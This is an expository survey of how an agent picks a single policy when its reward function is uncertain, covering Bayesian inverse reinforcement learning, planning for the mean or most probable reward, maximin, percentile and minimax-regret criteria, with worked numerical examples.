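# Choosing a single policy when the reward function is uncertain

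## One policy and several possible reward functions

Planning under reward uncertainty is the problem of choosing how to act when the reward function, which scores the outcomes, is uncertain. Most work on sequential decisions takes the reward function as given and studies only how to collect as much reward as possible. But the reward function is often the least trustworthy part of the model. Regan (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, noted that writing one precisely is hard and slow. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from the premise that even a finished reward function usually only approximates what its designer had in mind.

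The agent has several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. One of these functions is correct, and the agent must choose a single policy before learning which.

### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) and a distribution $p_0$ over starting states. At each step the agent sees the state and picks an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

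A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Its return under a reward function is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns.

It helps to split the return into what the policy does and what its actions are worth. Imagine a counter for every pair of state and action. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the counter for that pair goes up by 1 if this happens at the first step, by $\gamma$ at the second, by $\gamma^2$ at the third, and so on. The expected final readings are the policy's occupancy measure:

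$$u_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the readings always add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. (Conventions differ: Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, multiply by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to one.) Now write the rewards as a vector $r$, in the same order as the counters. The return is the inner product of the two vectors:

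$$\rho(\pi, r) = u_\pi^\top r = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The occupancy measure $u_\pi$ does not depend on the reward function. An agent that is uncertain among a hundred reward functions can therefore compute a policy's occupancy measure once and get each return with one inner product. The return is also linear in the reward, which the next section uses for its result on average rewards.

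One can go the other way too, from occupancy measures back to policies. A non-negative vector $u$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it balances at every state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a} u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s,a).$$

The left side counts how often the agent acts in $s'$, and the right side counts how often it gets there, by starting there or by moving in from elsewhere. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the policy. In a state that the agent never reaches, any action will do. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a vector under linear constraints. For a single known reward function, this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

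### The belief and the shortcut example

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over which reward function is correct. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer's true reward function as a random variable because the agent does not know it. In computations, the belief is usually a finite list of reward functions. Brown and colleagues describe using a sampling method to draw $N$ reward functions from the distribution, each of which then has probability $1/N$. A policy therefore has several possible returns, one for each reward function on the list.

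The smallest case that shows the difficulty has two reward functions and two actions. A robot has to reach a destination, either by the known road (A) or across unfamiliar ground (B), which is shorter but may be harmful to cross. The robot makes only one choice, so each payoff is also a return.

| Reward function | Probability | A: known road | B: unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
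| $r_2$ | 0.2 | 5 | −12 |

B is better by 5 if $r_1$ is correct, and A is better by 17 if $r_2$ is correct. No policy, even a randomised one, is best under both. A policy that takes B with probability $p$ has the occupancy measure $(1-p,\ p)$, so its return is $5 + 5p$ under $r_1$ and $5 - 17p$ under $r_2$. Increasing $p$ therefore raises the return under $r_1$ and lowers it under $r_2$.

An agent that knew the reward function would choose the policy with the larger number in that function's row. The table alone does not determine which policy an agent should choose when it doesn't know which row applies.

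### Where a belief comes from

A belief about the reward function can start as a prior carried over from earlier tasks. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of reward functions that made the evidence relatively likely and lowers the probability of the rest. This update depends on the assumed link between a person's reward function and the evidence that person produces.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the method for demonstrations. It combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour.) The paper assumes a good but fallible expert, who chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return still available after that action and $\beta$ sets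 how reliably the expert picks the better option. When $\beta$ is near zero, the expert's choices are almost random and the agent learns almost nothing from them.

A designer's stated reward function can also serve as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an observation made with particular training environments in mind, rather than as the definition of what the designer wants.

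Human comparisons are the third common source. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ and picks one. In the usual model, the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the first with probability $1/(1 + \exp(-\beta(G_1 - G_2)))$. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks each stretch half the time if the returns are equal, and picks the better one about 88% of the time if the returns differ by 2.

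The same methods apply to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as the state and the model's reply as the action in a one-step MDP. It starts with a broad bell-shaped prior over the weights of a reward function and updates it on pairs of replies, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the same model before that training. The width of the resulting distribution measures how many different reward functions still fit the behaviour. Developers can represent the same uncertainty more roughly with an ensemble of several reward models trained on human judgements.

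### Why the evidence leaves many reward functions possible

Skalse and Abate (2024) explain informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so their actions alone do not establish their reasons. In the extreme case, a reward function that assigns the same reward everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration by an optimal expert.

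More data does not remove the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given kind. One family of changes, potential shaping, is easy to follow by hand. Let rewards depend on the next state $s'$ as well, pick any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, and set

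$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$, from the starting state, remains. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Neither an optimal expert nor the fallible expert described above would behave differently.

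Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, represent uncertainty about the reward function as a set of possible reward functions. Each piece of feedback rules some out. For example, "this path is no better than that one" leaves only those under which the first path's return is lower than or equal to the second's. The reward functions consistent with all the feedback form the feasible set, which further feedback can shrink but never enlarge. A feasible set contains less information than a belief because it doesn't include how probable each reward function is. Without these probabilities, Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst reward function in the set.

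Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because an agent that only needs a good policy does not have to distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same one. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy, provided the agent acts in the environment where the data arose. These kinds of data include comparisons that follow the noisy model above. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that when the human sees everything relevant, such comparisons determine the optimal policy, though not necessarily the reward function.

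Comparisons without noise can be less informative than noisy ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some MDPs error-free preferences never contain enough information to recover the optimal policies. Error-free answers give only the order of the options. Knowing that someone ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst does not tell an agent whether that person would choose the middling one over a coin toss between the other two. If people err more often when options are close in value, the frequency of their errors also indicates how far apart the options are.

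Reward functions that explain an expert's behavior equally well can disagree when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for reaching the first state and 0 for the second, and another gives 0 and 4. Both average 2, so an expert has no reason to act differently under them. In a new environment where the action leads to the first state nine times in ten, it is worth 3.6 under the first reward function and 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when transition probabilities differ from those in training, data that can't distinguish such reward functions leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained. This strong result relies on rewards that depend on the next state, which not every model has.

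In the shortcut example, the two reward functions agree on the road, so demonstrations from places that have only roads are equally likely under both. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2, however many of these demonstrations the robot watches. These probabilities have to come from a source other than the demonstrations, which in practice is the prior.

The assumed link between a person's reward function and their behaviour may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that the usual models assume people discount the future at a constant rate and ignore risk, while behavioural research finds that they often do neither. A belief based on the wrong link can be confident but mistaken. The setting here assumes that the correct reward function is among the candidates, which sets that danger aside.

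### Unknown rewards, noisy rewards and unknown transitions

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a biased coin to separate ignorance from chance. Each flip reduces uncertainty about the coin's bias, but the next flip stays random however well the bias is known. Researchers call ignorance of a fixed quantity epistemic uncertainty and randomness in the process aleatoric uncertainty. For MDPs, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls these parametric and internal uncertainty.

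An unknown reward function is fixed, like the bias. If the robot made ten trips across the unfamiliar ground, it would collect 10 every time or −12 every time. If the payoff were noise instead, with a fresh draw on each trip, the robot would probably collect some of each. Noise with a known distribution doesn't complicate the definition of return, which is already an expectation, because one can replace the noisy reward with its expected value. Researchers disagree about whether an agent may treat its own ignorance in the same way, and much of the later work depends on the answer.

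When the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not, the same policy has a different occupancy measure under each candidate set of transitions, so a single occupancy measure can no longer represent it. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, therefore gave each candidate MDP its own occupancy measure and added a constraint requiring all of the measures to describe the same policy. That constraint equates ratios, so the problem is no longer linear.

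Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call known rewards with uncertain transitions the most difficult case. They also distinguish transitions that are drawn once and then stay fixed from transitions that are redrawn at each step. Much of the research on robust planning is about uncertain transitions, and its negative results need not hold when only the reward is unknown.

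### Committed and adaptive policies

A committed policy chooses actions based on the current state but does not use evidence about the reward gathered during execution. An adaptive policy uses that evidence to update the belief about the reward function and changes its choices to match. A robot with a committed policy can still turn around at a blocked road, because the blockage is part of the state, but it cannot treat a surprisingly low payoff as evidence that $r_2$ is the correct reward function.

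Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example in which one action pays 2 for certain and another pays 1, 3 or 5, always the same amount, though the agent does not know which. An adaptive agent tries the uncertain action once, then keeps it if it paid 3 or 5 and drops it if it paid 1. A committed agent has to fix its whole course of action before that first payoff arrives. (The "commitment" in the paper's title is a separate idea, a promise to other agents about where this one will be at a given time.)

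The two kinds of policy are equivalent when the agent observes nothing that gives information about the reward, or when it has only one choice to make. The robot's single trip is such a case. If the robot made the trip every day and saw its payoffs, it could tell $r_1$ from $r_2$ after one crossing, but it could use that knowledge on the second day only if its policy were adaptive.

What rule should an agent use to choose among policies whose returns vary across candidate reward functions? How much computation does it take to find the best policy under a given rule? How much return does an agent lose by committing to one policy and ignoring the rewards it encounters along the way?

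## Planning for the average reward, from 2007

The simplest way to get one policy out of a belief is to average the possible reward functions and plan as if the average were the true one. The mean reward of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_i P(r_i)\, r_i(s,a),$$

where $P(r_i)$ is the probability that $r_i$ is correct. In the shortcut example the mean reward is 5 for the known road and $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-12) = 5.6$ for the unfamiliar ground, so the robot takes B.

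Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that an agent seeking the highest expected return can plan for the average of its candidate reward functions without any loss of accuracy. It can replace a thousand candidates with their probability-weighted average and solve an ordinary MDP.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that a policy maximises expected return under the belief exactly when it is an optimal policy for the mean reward. The proof takes any policy $\pi$ and rewrites its expected return:

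$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_r[\rho(\pi,r)] &= \mathbb{E}_r[u_\pi^\top r] \\
&= u_\pi^\top\, \mathbb{E}_r[r] \\
&= u_\pi^\top \bar r \;=\; \rho(\pi,\bar r).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line expresses the return as the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward vector. The second line moves the expectation inside the inner product, which is allowed because $u_\pi$ does not depend on the reward function and the return is linear in $r$. The third line applies the definition of the mean reward. So each policy's expected return equals its return under $\bar r$, and a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

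The equality holds for each policy separately, so it also holds when the agent may choose only from a restricted set, such as the policies that stay within a cost budget. Lazzati and Metelli use it this way when they average over a bounded part of the feasible set and plan with its centroid, the mean reward when every reward function in that part has equal weight.

Ramachandran and Amir worked with finitely many states. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to continuous state spaces, where it requires swapping the order of the expectation over reward functions and an expectation over infinitely many possible paths. They justify the swap by assuming that returns are bounded.

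### The same policy minimises expected regret

Regret compares the policy's return with the best return achievable under the same reward function, $\rho^*(r)$. Its expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}_r[\rho^*(r) - \rho(\pi,r)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\rho^*(r)] - \rho(\pi,\bar r).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so minimizing expected regret means maximizing $\rho(\pi,\bar r)$. In the shortcut example, a robot that knew the reward function would earn 10 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, or 9 on average. The expected regret is $9 - 5 = 4$ for A and $9 - 5.6 = 3.4$ for B.

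Ramachandran and Amir stated their theorem in terms of this kind of loss. They listed the loss from every possible starting state and measured the size of the list with a $p$-norm, which adds the losses up when $p = 1$ and gives more weight to the largest ones as $p$ grows. They claimed slightly too much, because they stated the theorem for all $p$, but their proof only works when $p = 1$ or when there is a single starting state.

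A small example shows why. An agent chooses left or right once in each of two unconnected rooms, and two reward functions are equally likely. In room 1, left is better by 10 under the first function and right is better by 8 under the second. In room 2, left is better by 8 under the first function and right is better by 10 under the second. The policy that maximises the mean reward goes left in room 1 and right in room 2, so the larger of its two losses is 8 under either function. Going left in both rooms loses nothing under the first function, and loses 8 in room 1 and 10 in room 2 under the second, so the expected larger loss is 5. The error does not affect expected regret as defined above, which weights the starting states by fixed probabilities.

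An agent can also use the minimum expected regret to decide where more evidence would help. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute it for many possible environments and ask an expert for a demonstration in the one where it is largest. In the robot example, the minimum is zero in a place that has only roads and 3.4 in a place where the robot could also cross unfamiliar ground, so the second place is the better one for a demonstration. They prove that if the minimum is zero in every environment, the mean reward leads to an optimal policy in all of them. They prefer this measure to a general measure of uncertainty because an agent does not need to learn the rewards of states that no good policy visits.

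### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that the transitions are known or independent of the reward. If the transitions are uncertain too, the occupancy measure varies with them, and the second line of the proof holds only if the expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations. Independence guarantees this, so the agent can still use the mean reward, although it has to plan for several possible sets of transitions.

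Averaging the rewards and the transitions separately fails when the two are correlated. Suppose an action leads to a garden in one possible world and to a harbour in another, and each world has probability one half. In each world, the place the action leads to is worth 10 and the other place is worth nothing, so the action is certain to earn 10. But the mean reward of each place is 5, so an agent that averages separately would value the action at 5 and choose a sure 7 instead.

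The second line also requires an objective that is linear in the reward, so it fails if the agent cares about the spread of possible returns as well as their average. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), an agent knows every reward on a small grid almost exactly, except that of one tile. The paper starts with a belief about that tile's reward with mean −1 and standard deviation 10, then updates it on demonstrations. When the agent plans for the mean reward, it goes through the tile, because it values that route at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2. If it plans for the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the route through the tile drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

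In the shortcut example, the standard deviation of the return is 8.8 for B and 0 for A. B's average return is only 0.6 higher, so subtracting even a tenth of a standard deviation from each average makes the robot take the road.

Planning for the average reward assumes that the policy doesn't use evidence about the reward during execution. An adaptive policy sees different evidence under different reward functions and behaves differently in response, so it has a separate occupancy measure for each one. Its expected return therefore can't be calculated from the average reward alone.

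*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this matters a great deal. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and the agent must guess again, while a correct guess ends the episode. An agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely on new pictures. A second agent that ruled out each label after trying it performed just as well on the training pictures and much better on new ones.

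Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that always guesses the likelier label never finishes a fifth of the pictures, while one that eliminates wrong labels makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, also derived the best policy for an agent with no memory of its guesses. Without discounting, it should guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of its probability. In this example, the agent guesses the likelier label two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

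Guessing at random helps an agent that remembers nothing because the unknown label determines both which guess is right and when the episode ends, so the transitions are correlated with the reward. The task breaks two of the theorem's conditions.

### Planning for the most probable reward

Instead of averaging, an agent can plan for the most probable reward function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Javed and colleagues list both the mean and the MAP reward as common choices in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues describe both as risk-neutral, though only planning for the mean is sure to give the highest expected return.

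In the shortcut example, $r_1$ is the most probable reward function, so a robot planning for it takes B, as does a robot planning for the mean. They agree only because of the particular numbers in the example. If the reward for crossing the ground under $r_2$ were −20 instead of −12, B's mean reward would fall to 4 and the robot planning for the mean would take the road. The robot planning for the most probable reward function would still take B, however low that reward became.

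Choi and Kim (2011) make the main case for the MAP reward in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the mean averages over all reward functions, including the many that contradict the expert's behaviour, and that the resulting policy can contradict it too. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The expert always chooses the first action, which is optimal. The learner knows the three middle rewards and must infer the two at the ends, which lie between 0 and 1. If it plans for the mean reward, it chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state, while planning for the MAP reward reproduces the expert's policy.

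The example is correct, but the belief causes the problem. Choi and Kim centre the prior for each end reward on its true value, with a standard deviation of 1, and then cut it off at 0 and 1. This makes the priors nearly flat, with averages of about 0.47 and 0.54, although the true values are 0.1 and 1. The belief also allows for mistakes by the expert, so it keeps some weight on reward functions under which the observed actions were wrong. If the learner were sure that the expert was optimal, it would give those functions no weight, and the problem would disappear. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, so their average also makes that policy optimal.

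Experimental results are mixed. Choi and Kim ran both methods on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 squares, with ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. With the correct prior, the MAP reward led to a smaller loss of return in all four settings where they had results for both. The gap was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and small in the others, such as 0.45 against 0.54. Ramachandran and Amir had earlier found that the mean did substantially better than an older algorithm on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. They had also proved that the older algorithm is itself a form of MAP estimation when the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known.

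The results probably differ because Choi and Kim's demonstrations came from an optimal expert, while Ramachandran and Amir used imperfect demonstrations, which better fit the assumption of a fallible expert. Sampling error may also have worsened the mean's results in Choi and Kim's trials, since the method estimates the mean from random draws.

Ramachandran and Amir gave a further reason to prefer the mean to the most probable reward function. Beliefs about rewards usually have several separate peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest. In the extreme case, a belief is spread evenly over the feasible set, so no single reward function is most probable, but the mean still exists.

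### Choosing the policy most likely to be optimal

Another approach is to choose the policy that is most likely to be optimal. This can give a different result from planning for the most probable reward function. Suppose policy B is optimal under one reward function with probability 0.4, and policy A is optimal under two others with probability 0.3 each. Planning for the most probable function selects B, but A is more likely to be optimal, with a total probability of 0.6.

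Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy can be almost certainly optimal and still be worse than acting at random. Rahme gives the construction in full. There are two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always pays 0. Switching pays 1 at every step with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $-c$ at every step with probability $\varepsilon$. The policy "always switch" is therefore optimal with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Its expected return is

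$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon) - c\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-(c+1)\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A random policy that picks each action half the time earns exactly half of this. When $c > 1/\varepsilon - 1$, both returns are negative, so the random policy does better. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $c = 199$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, "always switch" is optimal with probability 99%, but its expected return is −10, compared with −5 for the random policy.

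Only the reward is uncertain here, so the mean-reward theorem applies. Switching has a mean reward of −1 per step, so an agent planning for the mean stays put and earns 0. Planning for the most probable reward would not have helped, since it also leads to "always switch".

Rahme also proves that the best policy under uncertainty may take only actions that are not optimal in any of the possible MDPs. For example, an agent might have three actions and two equally likely reward functions. The first action gives a reward of 10 under one function and 0 under the other, the second gives 0 and 10, and the third always gives 8. The third action is not the best under either reward function, but it has the highest mean reward. A method that chooses only among the policies optimal for each reward function would miss it.

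### Learning the mean reward from examples

Schwarzer and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the mean reward without first forming a belief about the reward function or modelling how people's behaviour depends on their goals. Their method, supervised reward inference, trains a neural network on tasks with known rewards, each paired with examples of behaviour. The network learns to predict the reward of a state from the behaviour. The behaviour may be clumsy or systematically wrong, as long as it comes from the same source in training and in use.

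The network learns the mean because training minimises squared error. If the same behaviour came with a reward of 10 in eight of ten tasks and −12 in the other two, the prediction with the smallest average squared error would be 5.6, the mean reward of B.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted rewards converge to the mean reward and the expected returns of the resulting policies converge to the highest possible. The last step of the proof bounds the loss caused by errors in the predicted rewards. If the predicted reward is never wrong by more than $\delta$, then any policy's predicted return is wrong by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one by that much each, so its return is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ below the best policy's. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the loss is at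 most 2. The proof assumes that the network can represent the mean reward, that training finds the best possible fit and that the labelled states cover the whole state space.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 0 or below.

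The method needs a lot of data for tasks like this. With more misleading demonstrations, the score was 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states missed part of the space, the predicted reward sometimes had false peaks there, and the trained policies went to them. These experiments test how well a network can infer rewards, but they don't compare the mean with other ways of handling the remaining uncertainty.

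### Does averaging throw the uncertainty away?

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that an agent that computes a distribution over reward functions and then plans for the mean ignores everything else about the distribution. A robot that was certain B's reward was 5.6 would act exactly like the one in the shortcut example, even though the robot in that example has a one in five chance of ending up with −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose risk-averse planning instead.

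Michael Cohen (2019), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argued that an agent doesn't act conservatively just because it is unsure of its goals, though people often expect it to do so until it knows more. The agent has a reason to hold back only if it expects future observations to change its belief. Otherwise, it acts as though the average of the possible goals were its real goal.

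The reply to the objection is that a risk-neutral agent with a correct belief loses nothing by averaging. Its goal is the highest expected return, and the theorem shows that the mean reward is enough to find a policy that achieves it. If the reward numbers already reflect how bad each outcome is, then −12 accounts for the full harm of the disaster, and an extra penalty for risk would count that harm twice.

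Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the agent should be risk-neutral. A common argument for risk neutrality, that gains and losses even out over many decisions, is weak here. The reward function is fixed, so a robot committed to B gets the same payoff on every trip. Gains and losses do even out across many robots whose reward functions are drawn independently, so someone who owns a thousand such robots has more reason to accept the average than someone who owns one.

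The belief also has to be accurate, because a small error can lead the robot to choose the wrong policy. B has the higher mean reward only while the probability of $r_2$ is below 5/22 (about 0.227). If the robot believes the probability is 0.2 but it is actually 0.25, B is worth 4.5 and the robot should have taken the road. The size of the disaster matters too, because B stops being the better choice once the payoff under $r_2$ falls below −15. Agents often have the least evidence about rare and extreme outcomes, and the mean reward can depend heavily on them.

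## Percentile and minimax-regret rules, 2007 to 2012

Planning for the mean reward maximizes expected return, but it doesn't guarantee any particular return under the true reward function. Operations researchers, who use MDPs for decisions such as when to replace a machine, wanted such a guarantee. In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), Delage and Mannor pointed out that the numbers in these models come from data, experience or a designer's judgement, so a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what the designer expected.

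Other researchers, including Regan and his co-author Craig Boutilier, assumed only a set of possible rewards without probabilities, such as an upper and a lower bound on each reward, so they had no mean reward to plan for.

### Maximin

Most earlier work on MDPs with uncertain parameters used maximin, which picks the policy whose return under its least favourable reward function is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ u_\pi^\top r.$$

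Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the agent considers possible. In the shortcut example, a robot that takes B with probability $p$ has a worst-case return of $5 - 17p$. This is highest at $p = 0$, so the robot takes A and is guaranteed a return of 5.

The formula contains no probabilities. The robot would still take the road if $r_2$ had a probability of one in a million, or if crossing the ground were worth 10,000 under $r_1$. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that maximin can lead to mediocre performance whatever the true parameters are. They added that the result depends heavily on the boundary of the set of possible parameters, which the modeller often chooses ad hoc.

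They measured the cost of this caution in a problem about a machine that wears out. In each period, the operator either replaces the machine at a known price or keeps running it and risks further wear. The operator has a best guess and a range for the running cost in each condition, and the range widens as the machine gets worse. The policy that was best for the guessed costs had an expected total cost of 16.79 if the guesses were right and 29.28 if every cost was at the top of its range. The maximin policy's expected total cost was about 12% higher in the first case, at 18.76, and about 12% lower in the second, at 25.68.

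Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, then simulated the same problem with 300 random sets of costs at each of three levels of severity. At the most severe level, every true cost fell in the upper half of its range. Xu found the maximin policy too conservative even there. Policies that maximised a weighted sum of the best-guess and worst-case returns did better, and moving just a tenth of the weight to the worst case made the policy much more robust while lowering its average performance only slightly. Maximin was probably too conservative because it optimises for the case where every cost is at the top of its range at once, which random draws almost never produce.

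Xu also defended maximin with a theory of choice called maxmin expected utility. In this theory, an agent that cannot settle on one probability distribution keeps a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected value over the set. Suppose the robot knows only that the probability of $r_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The expected return of B is then between 3.4 and 7.8, and the robot takes the road because 3.4 is less than 5. If the range were 0.18 to 0.22, the lowest value for B would be 5.16 and the robot would cross.

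The rule is ordinary maximin when the set contains every distribution over the candidates, and planning for the mean reward when the set contains only one. The defence therefore supports maximin for an agent with no usable probabilities, but not for a robot that trusts its figures of 0.8 and 0.2. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, addressed cases between these extremes by describing the uncertainty with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. An agent can then use rough information about probabilities without claiming to know them exactly.

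### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor's rule uses the belief but looks at one point of the distribution of returns instead of the average. The agent chooses a confidence level $1-\varepsilon$ and finds the policy with the highest return that it can count on with that probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_r\big(u_\pi^\top r \ge y\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

At 80% confidence, the robot takes B, because B's return is at least 10 with probability 0.8, while A's is always 5. At 90% confidence, it must also account for $r_2$, which lowers the return it can count on from B to −12. A's return is still 5, so the robot takes A. In this example, the rule gives the same answer as maximin at any confidence level above 80%.

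Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, present such criteria as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views. A bell-shaped (normal) belief shows how this works. If the reward vector has mean $\bar r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, each policy's return is also normally distributed, and the return that the agent can count on is

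$$u_\pi^\top \bar r \;-\; z_{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{u_\pi^\top \Sigma\, u_\pi},$$

where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the matching point of the standard normal distribution. It is 1.28 at 90% confidence and 2.33 at 99%. At 50% it is zero, so the agent plans for the mean reward, and below 50% it is negative, so the agent favours policies with uncertain returns. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean, as in the example of the uncertain tile, corresponds to a confidence level of about 98%.

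One of Delage and Mannor's test problems is deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine. The transitions are uncertain because the rate of deterioration is unknown, so the problem does not directly test the rule on unknown rewards. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) later reused the problem in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*.

With a normal belief, a policy's standard deviation also determines how bad its worst outcomes are. With other beliefs it does not, so the criterion can ignore a disastrous outcome. At 80% confidence, the robot would take B just as readily if the payoff under $r_2$ were −12,000, because the rule ignores the remaining 20% of cases. The rule can also fail to prefer a better policy. Suppose a third route is worth 8 under $r_1$ and 5 under $r_2$. It is never worse than the road and usually better, but at 90% confidence both score 5. Maximin has the same flaw, and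 in both cases the agent could break the tie by comparing average returns.

Regan and Boutilier objected that the percentile approach is neither fully Bayesian nor able to bound performance, though they acknowledged that it can be less pessimistic than maximin. It does bound performance with a stated probability, which may be what an operator wants if an occasional bad result is tolerable. An operator who fears a disaster can raise the confidence level, but this only works if the operator knows roughly how likely the disaster is. A 90% level protects against a disaster with probability 0.2 but not one with probability 0.05.

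The percentile criterion is also closely related to maximin. If a set of reward functions has a total probability of 90%, then a policy will achieve at least its worst return over that set with probability at least 90%. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses this kind of worst-case planning as an approximation, because finding the exact answer is computationally hard in general. It is hard because the best 10% of the probability to leave out depends on the policy.

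### Minimax regret

Maximin and the percentile criterion both judge a policy by its return alone. Xu and Mannor (2009) instead used regret, a comparative measure, in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*. Xu gave the example of investors who want to "beat the market", for whom the same percentage of growth can be a success or a failure depending on how others did in the same market.

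Regan and Boutilier's work on the same rule also first appeared in 2009. They traced it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who had suggested it in the 1950s without endorsing it. Their definition has three stages:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(\pi, r) &= \max_{\pi'}\ u_{\pi'}^\top r - u_\pi^\top r, \\
MR(\pi, \mathcal{R}) &= \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ R(\pi, r), \\
MMR(\mathcal{R}) &= \min_{\pi}\ MR(\pi, \mathcal{R}).
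\end{aligned}
$$

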